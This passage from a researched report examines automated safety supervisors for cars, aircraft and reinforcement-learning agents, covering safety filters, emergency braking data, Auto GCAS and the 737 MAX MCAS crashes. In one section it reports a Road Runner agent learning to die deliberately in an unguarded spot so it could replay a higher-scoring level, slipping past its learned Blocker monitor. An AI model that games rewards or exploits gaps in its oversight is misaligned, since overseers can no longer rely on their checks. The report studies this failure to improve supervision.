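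Without the condition on the final state, which is easy to overlook, a filter can allow a command that makes a collision unavoidable. Suppose the filter looks only one second ahead and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the stopped vehicle. After one second, the car will still be 10 metres from the vehicle, so no predicted state breaks a rule. But the car needs more than 33 metres to stop, so it is already certain to hit the vehicle. A filter that required the plan to end at a standstill would have rejected the command that led to this situation. To include the whole stop, it would need to look at least 3.3 seconds ahead.

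*A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* (Nezami, Männel and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that tests and corrects commands in separate steps. It predicts where the proposed command would take the car in the next time step, then searches for any sequence of commands that could keep the car safe from there. If it finds none, it rejects the proposed command and applies one saved from the previous successful search. A backup controller then takes over.

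Nezami and colleagues also define the detection lead time as the period between the supervisor's prediction of a problem and the moment when the car can no longer avoid a collision. Ideally, it equals the time needed to intervene. If it is shorter, the supervisor acts too late to prevent a collision, and if it is longer, the supervisor takes over before it has to. To allow for model errors, they enlarge obstacles in the supervisor's calculations, which reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

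Predictive filters can handle steering, several obstacles and limits on the controls in one calculation, without a formula for the entire safe set, but they need much more computing power on the road than a simple barrier function. If the computer does not finish a new plan in time, the machine has to fall back on the last valid one. Preventing crashes may also not be enough, since a car could weave within its lane without breaking a safety rule. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that make the car settle towards a chosen path, and demonstrates them on a driver assistance problem.

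### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The methods so far can protect a car against anything other road users might physically do, but applying them this strictly would make ordinary driving impossible. An oncoming car on a two-lane road could swerve at any moment, so a supervisor that always required an escape route would never let two cars pass each other.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety deals with this by assuming that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. It turns some common rules of careful driving into formulas, including this one for the minimum distance between a car and the vehicle in front:

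d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The rear car travels at v_r and the front vehicle at v_f. The formula assumes that the front vehicle brakes at b_max, the hardest braking a driver should reasonably expect. During the response time ρ, the rear car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

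When the front vehicle is stationary and the rear car is not accelerating, the formula gives the same 37.3 metres as before. In a second case, both are moving at 20 m/s, the front vehicle could brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response. The minimum distance is then 13.7 metres with a response time of 0.2 seconds and 51.3 metres with a response time of 1.5 seconds.

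If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to make a "proper response", which here means braking at b_min or harder once the response time has passed. The method also has rules for moving sideways, giving way and driving where the view is limited. It needs only a few arithmetic operations for each nearby vehicle, the least computation of the four methods.

The guarantee is mostly about responsibility. If everyone follows the rules and the assumed limits are right, the cars will not collide, so a collision means that someone has broken a rule or exceeded a limit. A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash it did not cause.

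The choice of limits can therefore matter more than the formula. A front vehicle that hits something may stop much faster than its brakes allow, which violates the assumption about b_max. The minimum distance to a moving vehicle also does not protect against an object hidden in front of that vehicle. When the lead car in the Swedish experiments suddenly changed lanes, the drivers behind needed enough room to stop for a stationary object. A 13.7-metre gap to the lead car would not be enough by itself, so the supervisor would also have to apply the rule for limited visibility.

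### Several drivers at one junction

A supervisor can also protect several human drivers at once. *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (Altché, Qian and de La Fortelle, 2017) describes one for junctions, motorway merges and roundabouts. Twice a second, a roadside computer receives each car's position and speed and the acceleration its driver is requesting. The computer does nothing if it finds that all the cars could follow those requests for the next half-second and still be able to avoid each other afterwards.

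If they could not, the computer chooses safe accelerations that change the drivers' requests as little as possible:

minimise the sum of w_i(u_i − u_i,requested)² over all the cars

Altché and colleagues call this minimally deviating supervision. The weight w_i allows the computer to favour some vehicles, such as ambulances. Suppose two cars are approaching the same point, with car A accelerating at 1 m/s² and car B holding its speed. The computer can prevent a collision by making A brake at 1 m/s² or B brake at 3 m/s². With both weights set to 1, the squared deviation from the requested acceleration is (−1 − 1)² = 4 for A and (−3 − 0)² = 9 for B, so A brakes. If A is an ambulance with a weight of 3, its weighted deviation rises to 12, and B brakes instead.

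Railways often require every train in an area to make an emergency stop after an incident. The roadside supervisor instead intervenes only with the cars at risk, and may only need to slow them slightly. But a small total change can still be large for an individual driver, who might press the accelerator and feel the car brake.

Deciding which car goes first is the hard part. If every pair of cars could meet, ten cars have up to 2⁴⁵ possible orders, or about 35 trillion. The computer discards whole groups of orders once it has shown that none of them can be the best. A desktop computer found an answer within half a second in 90% of cases with up to about ten cars.

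Altché and colleagues prove that the computer only needs to predict far enough ahead that each car either can stop before the conflict area or already has a safe plan for leaving it. A single car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds to stop, plus half a second for the command already under way. Queues of cars and the time needed to clear the junction make the prediction period longer.

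At a junction, the computer must keep traffic moving as well as prevent collisions, because otherwise it could keep everyone safe by stopping them all for good. The design requires cars to keep moving through areas where stopping would block others. The proof shows that every car always has a way out, but it does not ensure fairness. In heavy traffic, the computer could hold one driver at the entrance for a very long time.

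Radio messages can also be lost. The computer sends each car a sequence of safe accelerations, so the car can follow the old sequence if a new one does not arrive. Altché and colleagues assume that up to 30% of messages fail and that the computer sends 20 a second. The chance of losing every message for half a second is then about six in a million. In that time, a car that accelerates when it should be braking would end up about 1.3 metres out of place, so a safety margin could cover the error. The six-in-a-million estimate assumes that messages fail independently, but a lorry blocking the signal could make several in a row fail.

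Altché and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, where every car was connected and each driver held a chosen speed regardless of other cars. They suggest assuming that an unconnected car could be anywhere it can reach under maximum acceleration or braking. This keeps the connected cars around it safe but may often force them to give way, so their drivers would have less reason to want the system.

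### Learning how other drivers behave

A car in ordinary traffic has to predict what other drivers might do, because it doesn't receive their requests. Engineers can describe the possibilities with a forward reachable set, which contains every position another vehicle could reach within a given time. The set's size depends heavily on the accelerations the engineers allow for. If another driver might accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², then after four seconds the vehicle could be up to 24 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. With a limit of 0.2 m/s², the difference is at most 1.6 metres.

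A supervisor that avoids the larger area will often find no usable gap in dense traffic, but one that assumes the smaller area will be unprepared for sudden braking. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to avoid this choice by learning each driver's limits during the trip. The program records the accelerations it observes and fits an ellipse around them. If a driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program enlarges it and recalculates where that vehicle could go.

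The car then makes two plans, each four seconds long. The efficient plan assumes that other vehicles will keep a constant speed, while the contingency plan avoids every position in their reachable sets. Both begin with the same 0.4 seconds of driving, so the car can start on the efficient plan and still switch to the contingency plan. The calculation took 34 milliseconds on average, less than the 80 milliseconds between updates. In simulated motorway traffic, this approach was faster than planning for the worst case, and neither had a collision.

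Yang and colleagues built a planner that drives the car, but a supervisor could use the same reachable sets to check another controller's commands. In either role, the proof of safety applies only while other drivers stay within the limits the program has learned. If a driver cruises gently for ten minutes and then brakes at 6 m/s², the program can enlarge its ellipse only after it has observed the braking. The proof for normal driving does not cover this sudden braking, because it assumes that the program goes longer than the full planning period without needing such an update.

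Engineers can restore that protection by including worst-case accelerations from the start, but they then lose the advantage of learning. As a compromise, they could set a minimum size for the ellipse, large enough to cover the hard braking any driver might need to do. The planner could still learn about less urgent behaviour, such as how readily a driver changes lanes.

### What "guaranteed safe" means

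All of these guarantees are conditional. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, a complete guarantee would say that the car will not hit the vehicle, provided that:

- the car is still able to stop when the supervisor starts working;
- the sensors detect the vehicle, and any errors in distance and speed stay within known limits;
- the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and slow the car by at least 6 m/s² on that particular road;
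- the vehicle ahead, and anyone else who could affect the outcome, stays within the behaviour the model allows;
- the computer finishes every check on time, and nothing prevents its commands from reaching the brakes; and
- the calculation includes every kind of harm that matters.

The last condition depends on what engineers choose to count as harm. The supervisor that Sahin and colleagues built keeps the car's centre of gravity between the track boundaries, but a wheel can still cross them. It also does not check whether the car might roll over.

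Margins can relax some of the conditions. If the measured speed might be 1 metre per second too low and the measured distance 2 metres too long, the supervisor can start braking at 43 metres instead of 37.3. The guarantee then holds for errors up to those sizes, but the supervisor intervenes earlier and causes more false alarms.

When a supervisor uses a neural network, its guarantee also requires the network's approximation to be accurate wherever the car might go. Engineers can test a brake or time a computer before the car is sold, but they have much less control over what other drivers do. When safety depends on other drivers, the guarantee is only as reliable as the engineers' assumptions about how people behave.

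## What is the case for replacing the human, and what evidence supports it?

The argument for replacing human supervisors with programs has five premises:

1. Some dangers develop faster than people can respond.
2. A program's attention does not fade.
3. Engineers can write the harms that matter as conditions that a model can check.
4. Engineers can verify the program before anyone relies on it.
5. Human supervision needs too much labour as fleets grow.

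Speed, attention or labour alone may be reason enough to want to replace a human supervisor, but a program may not be able to do the job. For a program to do the job, engineers must always be able to define the harms and verify the program.

The reasons for replacing the human also differ between machines. In a Level 2 car, the reason is that the driver's attention is unreliable. Their supervision costs the manufacturer nothing, since they are already in the car. With delivery robots, the reason is labor costs, because a company has to pay everyone who watches its robots. The supervisor's reaction speed hardly matters, since a delivery robot can usually stop and wait.

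### Is the person too slow, too inattentive or too expensive?

In the earlier stopping-distance example, a program could prevent a collision with an obstacle that first appeared up to 1.3 seconds too late for a person to stop the car.

Many dangers leave more time than that. The stationary Honda in San Antonio was in view for 12 seconds, so an attentive person could have avoided it. In Austin, the Waymo car had already stopped for the school bus when it requested help, so a correct answer mattered more than a quick one.

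The premise about attention is well supported. A program runs the same check on every cycle, even after months of good driving. But constant checking doesn't guarantee detection. The Ford in Philadelphia monitored the road until the crash, but its sensors detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact. People can also switch a program off, as Uber did with the Volvo's own emergency braking.

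The amount of labour needed for supervision depends on what the supervisors do. Waymo would need 3,000 people on duty to have one person continuously watch each of its 3,000 cars, but it needs only about 70 because they just answer requests from the cars. Saving labour is therefore a strong reason to replace people who monitor continuously, but a much weaker reason to replace people who answer requests.

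### Which harms can a model check?

Some harms are easy to define. An aircraft must stay above the ground, and a car must keep a positive distance from the vehicle ahead. A program can check both using position, speed, and a map or sensor reading.

It is harder to define harms that depend on what other people are doing or what a signal means. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may satisfy every rule about distance and still block an ambulance. Engineers can add rules for ambulances and school buses, but they have to think of each case first.

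The premise that engineers can write down the harms is weakest where dangers are varied and people recognise them more easily than they can describe them. Two research groups ran into this problem when they tried to automate human oversight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) let a human overseer decide which actions were catastrophic, and argued that hand-written rules would not work where accidents are diverse. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed that a person overseeing a self-driving car brakes because a crash seems likely, without consulting a model of the vehicle's motion.

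When a harm is hard to define, engineers can record when people intervene and train a classifier to do the same, but the resulting supervisor is harder to verify. They can prove that a stopping-distance formula is correct for a given mathematical model of the car, but they can only test a classifier on examples, which may not resemble the conditions on the road.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most widely used automated supervisor, and its main task is easy to define. Some of the best data on it come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports of crashes in 16 states.

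Cars with emergency braking may be driven more, or by different people, than cars without it. To allow for this, the analysts compared how often each group of cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. Being hit from behind reflects how much a car is on the road but should not depend on its own emergency brake. The estimated reduction is:

Reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) / (striking ÷ struck, without it)

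Suppose cars without the system hit 1,000 vehicles and are hit by 1,000, a ratio of 1. If cars with the system hit 500 vehicles and are hit by 1,000, their ratio is 0.5, and the reduction is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. The real analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

| Crash type and system | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
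| Hitting the vehicle ahead, emergency braking | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Injuring a pedestrian or cyclist, pedestrian emergency braking | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Running off the road, lane departure warning only | 2% | −0.5% to 4.7% |
| Running off the road, warning and lane keeping | 5.3% | 3.1% to 7.4% |

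Halving a common type of crash is a large benefit. The systems also seem to be improving: they reduced these crashes by an estimated 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023.

The method could overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking causes other drivers to hit the car from behind. If it made such crashes 5% more common, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. But NHTSA's *PARTS* reports a 50% reduction in a separate analysis based on how far each vehicle had travelled, compared with 48% by the usual method. That makes a large error of this kind unlikely.

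The figures could also be too low because the analysts knew which cars were built with emergency braking, but not whether it was switched on when they crashed.

The results for pedestrians are much weaker, even though "do not hit a pedestrian" is as easy to write down as "do not hit the car ahead". This is probably because pedestrians are harder to predict, since they can step off the kerb with little warning while a car ahead mostly stays in its lane. Engineers can define a harm clearly and still lack a good enough model of how it happens.

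PARTS plausibly suggests that the reduction in serious and fatal crashes is smaller because these crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. The estimate of this reduction is also based on far fewer crashes.

A later analysis, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found three conditions in which cars with emergency braking make up an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes: older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. These associations do not measure the system's effectiveness, but reduced grip is a plausible explanation for the result on wintry roads. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 37 metres to stop if it can slow by 6 m/s². On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 104 metres, so a supervisor that times its braking for normal grip will brake far too late.

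### Help for a driver, or a replacement?

In most of these crashes, a person was driving and a program was supervising. A program that replaced a human supervisor would instead have to catch an automated driver's errors without a person's help. We can learn little from the 49% reduction about how well that would work.

All the cars with emergency braking also had forward collision warning. Some drivers must have avoided a crash by braking in response to the warning, before the automatic brakes were needed. The study counts those cases as successes of the system, although the driver did the braking.

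An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose driving automation makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the person watching it misses 20% of them, leaving 200 that would each cause a crash. If emergency braking prevents half of those crashes, 100 remain. Without the person, emergency braking has to deal with all 1,000 errors, and if it still prevents only half of the crashes, 500 remain.

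The emergency brake would have to prevent 90% of the crashes to keep the total at 100 without the person. It might prevent more than 50%, because many of the errors people used to catch may be easy ones. It might do worse if it shares sensors with the driving automation and so misses the same obstacles.

The effect of replacing a human supervisor depends heavily on how good that person was. Removing someone who slept through every error would change nothing. The case for replacement is therefore strongest where human supervision is already poor, even if the automated supervisor is not especially good.

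A proper test would compare, on similar roads, automation supervised by a human, by a program, and by both. The PARTS studies instead tested whether a program helps people who are driving, and they clearly showed that it does.

### Can a regulator verify the program in advance?

The US government has tried to turn emergency braking into a testable legal requirement. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024, and Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its demands. New cars and light trucks must:

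- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph;
- brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian; and
- detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. In November 2024, it made small revisions, such as clarifying the warning signals and correcting one pedestrian test (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the next month.

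On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is not yet final. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

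NHTSA justified the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. High speed is hard partly because the car has to recognise the obstacle from much farther away. At 62 mph, with the same brakes as before, it needs about 70 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle, nearly twice as far as at 45 mph (20 metres per second).

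In Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. It also finds the decision confusing, because the same government department is speeding up the introduction of driverless vehicles that rely on automatic braking. The two policies are inconsistent, although a driverless vehicle may have better sensors than an ordinary car. Nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay mainly affects how well it must perform.

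NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms, which are harder to verify than misses. A tester can check for misses by putting a dummy in front of a car and seeing whether it stops. But no reasonable amount of track testing will reveal that a car brakes unnecessarily once every 50,000 miles. A million such cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would brake unnecessarily 200,000 times a year.

Good results in standard tests may not carry over to slightly different situations. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported that AAA, the American motoring organisation, had tested four 2026 car models. Emergency braking prevented collisions in standardised junction scenarios, but three of the four cars failed to avoid a vehicle that turned into their path.

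### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides stronger evidence that a program can act without a capable person. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, says on its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. A sponsored article in Defense One, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), gives a count of 10 pilots and 9 aircraft.

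In one case, a trainee pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* attributes the blackout to acceleration, which can drain blood from a pilot's brain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the system detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. It carried out all four steps of supervision while the pilot was unable to act.

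The system satisfies the premises of the argument unusually well:

- A diving fighter can reach the ground within seconds, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all.
- The harm is easy to define, and the ground doesn't move. The system compares the aircraft's GPS position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, as AFRL describes.
- One backup manoeuvre works in most situations. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, but a fighter rarely has anything close above it.
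- Engineers could test the system repeatedly before pilots relied on it.

Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 560. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works when the system starts it, but weaker evidence that the system can handle map errors or emergencies the testers did not think to include.

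The recovery starts automatically, but only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it has few nuisance activations when someone is deliberately flying low. The pilot can still override it.

AFRL says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is the developer's estimate of what the system can do, not a comparison of death rates before and after its introduction.

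The number of saves has no comparison group either, but it is easier to interpret than most counts of prevented accidents, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have died without the system. When a car's emergency brake acts, the driver might have avoided the car ahead anyway.

Even so, the system replaces the pilot only during a recovery, and it cannot fly the mission or land the aircraft. The trainee survived because the system kept the aircraft in the air until a person could fly it again.

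### Training a program to replace its overseer

Researchers who train robots with reinforcement learning have tried to remove the human supervisor completely. In this method, an agent (the program being trained) tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. It normally has to cause a disaster before it learns to avoid it, so somebody needs to stop the agent first.

Saunders and colleagues tested a way to do this in three Atari games. For about four hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The game substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. After training, the Blocker replaced the person and supervised the agent at full speed.

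The researchers chose a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defences. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level, which can happen in more varied ways. The Blocker cut these deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but many still occurred.

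An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could score more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it repeat the first. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but the agent eventually learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger because it had seen few examples like it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervisor.

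The agent tried many actions at random and repeated those that earned points, so even without trying to deceive the Blocker, it was likely to eventually find any gap in the Blocker's knowledge that led to a higher score. This is a serious problem for the premise about verification, since a supervisor can pass its tests and perform well for millions of frames, then fail because the controller it supervises has changed.

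Human mistakes had also contributed, because the Blocker was trained to imitate a person and learned from that person's errors. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retrained it, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

The experiment gave another reason to prefer an automated supervisor, which is that the agents needed permanent supervision and no person could keep watching indefinitely. Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because they gradually forgot about a danger they had been avoiding and then had to experience it again. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move about once every 100 episodes.

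### How much human labour does the training take?

Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost of the human phase with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations a person must watch to see one catastrophic example, and N is the number of such examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the total human time was about 4.4 hours.

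The agent attempted catastrophes often at first, which kept ρ low. Once it learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would have taken 111 days of continuous watching. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year.

Replacing the human supervisor is therefore more expensive when the machine is safer, because the classifier has fewer dangerous examples to learn from. Suppose a test car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph. Collecting 120 examples would take 1.2 million miles, or 40,000 hours of driving. One safety driver would need about 20 years, but 100 drivers working full-time could finish in ten weeks. A company that already employs safety drivers could afford that. The greater difficulty is that driving has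 many kinds of catastrophe, while the 120 examples used in Pong were enough for only one simple kind.

### Predicting the catastrophe first

Later researchers tried to reduce the labour by giving the agent a model of its surroundings. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used two small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without entering fire or water. The agent first learned to predict the results of its actions, and used those predictions to plan its early moves. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a classifier took over.

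The table gives the number of times that each agent entered a catastrophic state during training.

| Method | Fire world | Water world |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learning with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues call this a fivefold reduction, but their counts show at least a sevenfold drop when both agents have a blocker. In both worlds, the model-based start alone prevented more catastrophes than the blocker alone.

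Some dangerous moves still got through in both worlds. In the water world, the blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the model-based agent caught every dangerous move in a separate set of test examples, but the agent still entered the water 22 times. The test examples probably did not cover everything the agent later tried, so the perfect test result was weak evidence of how well the blocker would work in use.

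These early blockers also evaluated one action at a time, which works only if the agent can still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of that kind.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues addressed this with a program that uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead before each action. A group of classifiers trained on human labels then estimates whether any predicted state is catastrophic. If the risk is too high, a planner chooses a safer action. The method resembles a predictive safety filter, except that the program learns both its model of motion and its definition of danger from data.

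One experiment used two versions of a sliding puck that had to avoid a forbidden area. The first could stop in a single step, while the second needed about a dozen. A blocker that judged only the next action protected only the first puck. A blocker that looked ahead protected both, with almost no catastrophes.

The human work took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot. Xu and colleagues kept it short partly by starting some runs close to the obstacle, which made dangerous examples common. Developers can do this in a simulator, but doing it on a public road would deliberately create danger. The method also has no proof of safety, and someone has to choose how far ahead it looks.

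Other researchers have reduced the person's role gradually. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained simulated drones with human demonstrations and interventions, and the person had less to do as the drones improved.

More recent supervisors can avoid human labelling. Sahin and colleagues tested one on a full-size car in 2026. It learned its safe set from a model of the car's motion, so nobody had to watch thousands of dangerous moments. This removes most of the labour, but someone must again define harm in advance. Sahin and colleagues could define it as crossing the edge of a track. The person watching the Atari games needed no such definition and could block a move because it looked dangerous.

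## When does a model-based supervisor fail?

The supervisor in the stopped-vehicle example waits to brake until the car is 37.3 metres from the obstacle. That distance is correct only if the car can decelerate at 6 m/s², the sensors have measured the gap correctly and the obstacle exists.

### A slippery road

Suppose the road is slippery and the car can slow by only 3 m/s². At 20 metres per second, it travels 4 metres before the brakes take effect, which leaves 33.3 metres for braking. Its speed when it reaches the obstacle is:

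√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) = 14.1 metres per second

That is about 51 km/h. The supervisor followed its rule exactly, but the car has lost only half its kinetic energy. Smaller errors also cause crashes, because a supervisor that waits until the last moment leaves no spare distance.

| Braking the road allows | Impact speed if braking starts at 37.3 m | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0 | 37.3 m |
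| 5 m/s² | 8.2 m/s | 44.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 11.5 m/s | 54.0 m |
| 3 m/s² | 14.1 m/s | 70.7 m |

Designers could always assume that the car can brake at only 3 m/s², although ice can offer less. The supervisor would then need 70.7 metres of clear road, and on a dry day it would brake 1.7 seconds before it had to. The F-16 researchers wanted an automatic recovery to start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so a supervisor that brakes this early would probably annoy drivers. In moving traffic, with the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety figures, the minimum gap to the car in front would grow from 13.7 to 48.4 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

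Measuring the grip would be better, but ordinary driving reveals little about it. If a car slows at 2 m/s² for a junction without skidding, the road offers at least enough grip for that, but may not offer any more. Only hard braking reveals the limit, and by then it may be too late. Temperature and rain sensors can suggest that a road is slippery, and the supervisor can then limit the car's speed instead of requiring more space. At 14.4 metres per second (52 km/h), the car could stop within 37.3 metres even on this road.

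Engineers can also treat grip probabilistically and accept a small risk of collision. Yang and colleagues object to a common version of this approach, which describes other drivers' behaviour with a bell curve, because real driving doesn't follow one. The same problem can arise with grip. Suppose a road allows braking at up to 6 m/s² on 95% of trips and only 3 m/s² on the other 5%. A bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a limit of 3 m/s² or lower on about one trip in 150,000, but the limit is that low on one trip in 20.

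Nezami and colleagues chose a fixed margin but measured how large it needed to be. Their supervisor predicts the car's motion with a simplified model. They ran this model alongside a more detailed simulation from many starting points, recorded how far the two differed after one time step, and enlarged the obstacles to cover the largest sideways error. They then steered the simulated car towards an obstacle in 64 scenarios, at speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second. The supervisor intervened in time in every scenario, usually 1 to 2 metres before it had to.

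That drawback is small compared with the protection, but the margin covers only the difference between two models. If the detailed simulation assumes a dry road, a margin based on it will be too small for ice.

### One faulty sensor

Margins can also cover small measurement errors. Yang and colleagues start each prediction from an ellipse around another vehicle's measured position and speed. This works if the vehicle is half a metre from where the sensors place it, but not if the sensors have missed it completely. A supervisor that shares its sensors with the nominal controller will usually miss the same vehicle and treat the road as empty.

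Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software that can override people relies on one bad reading. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too high an angle can make the wing stall and lose lift. When MCAS received a high reading during manual flight with the flaps up, it moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS had a supervisor's authority to act against the pilots, although it did not predict the aircraft's path as a model-based supervisor would.

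The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes the second crash, which killed all 157 people on board in March 2019. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read more than 15.3. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the software commanded the nose down for nine seconds. The captain pulled back with a force of more than 90 pounds (about 400 newtons) and used a switch to trim the nose back up. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, the software commanded the nose down again.

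MCAS issued four nose-down commands, although the third did not move the tail. After the fourth, the nose kept dropping even though the investigators calculated that the crew was pulling with up to 110 pounds of force. The recorders stopped about 23 seconds after that command began, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and that the NTSB contested their report.

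A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189 people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the official finding that MCAS was designed to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

Pilots were supposed to protect against such a fault. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so the crew had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded and the nose kept dropping. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and stopped the commands by switching off the electric trim.

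### Would a second sensor help?

A simple plausibility check could have caught the Ethiopian fault, because an airliner in a normal climb cannot have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees. It might not have caught the Lion Air fault, because a reading 21 degrees too high can still be physically possible. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed both faults. Boeing has since redesigned how MCAS uses the sensors.

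A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is correct. MCAS could respond to a disagreement by doing nothing, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. In a car's emergency braking system, however, if the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, doing nothing may cause a crash, while braking may be a response to a false alarm. A third sensor adds cost but allows a majority vote, which works as long as two sensors do not fail in the same way.

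The benefit of separate sensors depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose the driving software misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the supervisor, with its own sensors, misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one obstacle in 100,000. But suppose a tenth of the driving software's misses occur in conditions such as thick fog that also blind the supervisor. The share that both miss is then:

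1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about 1 in 9,200

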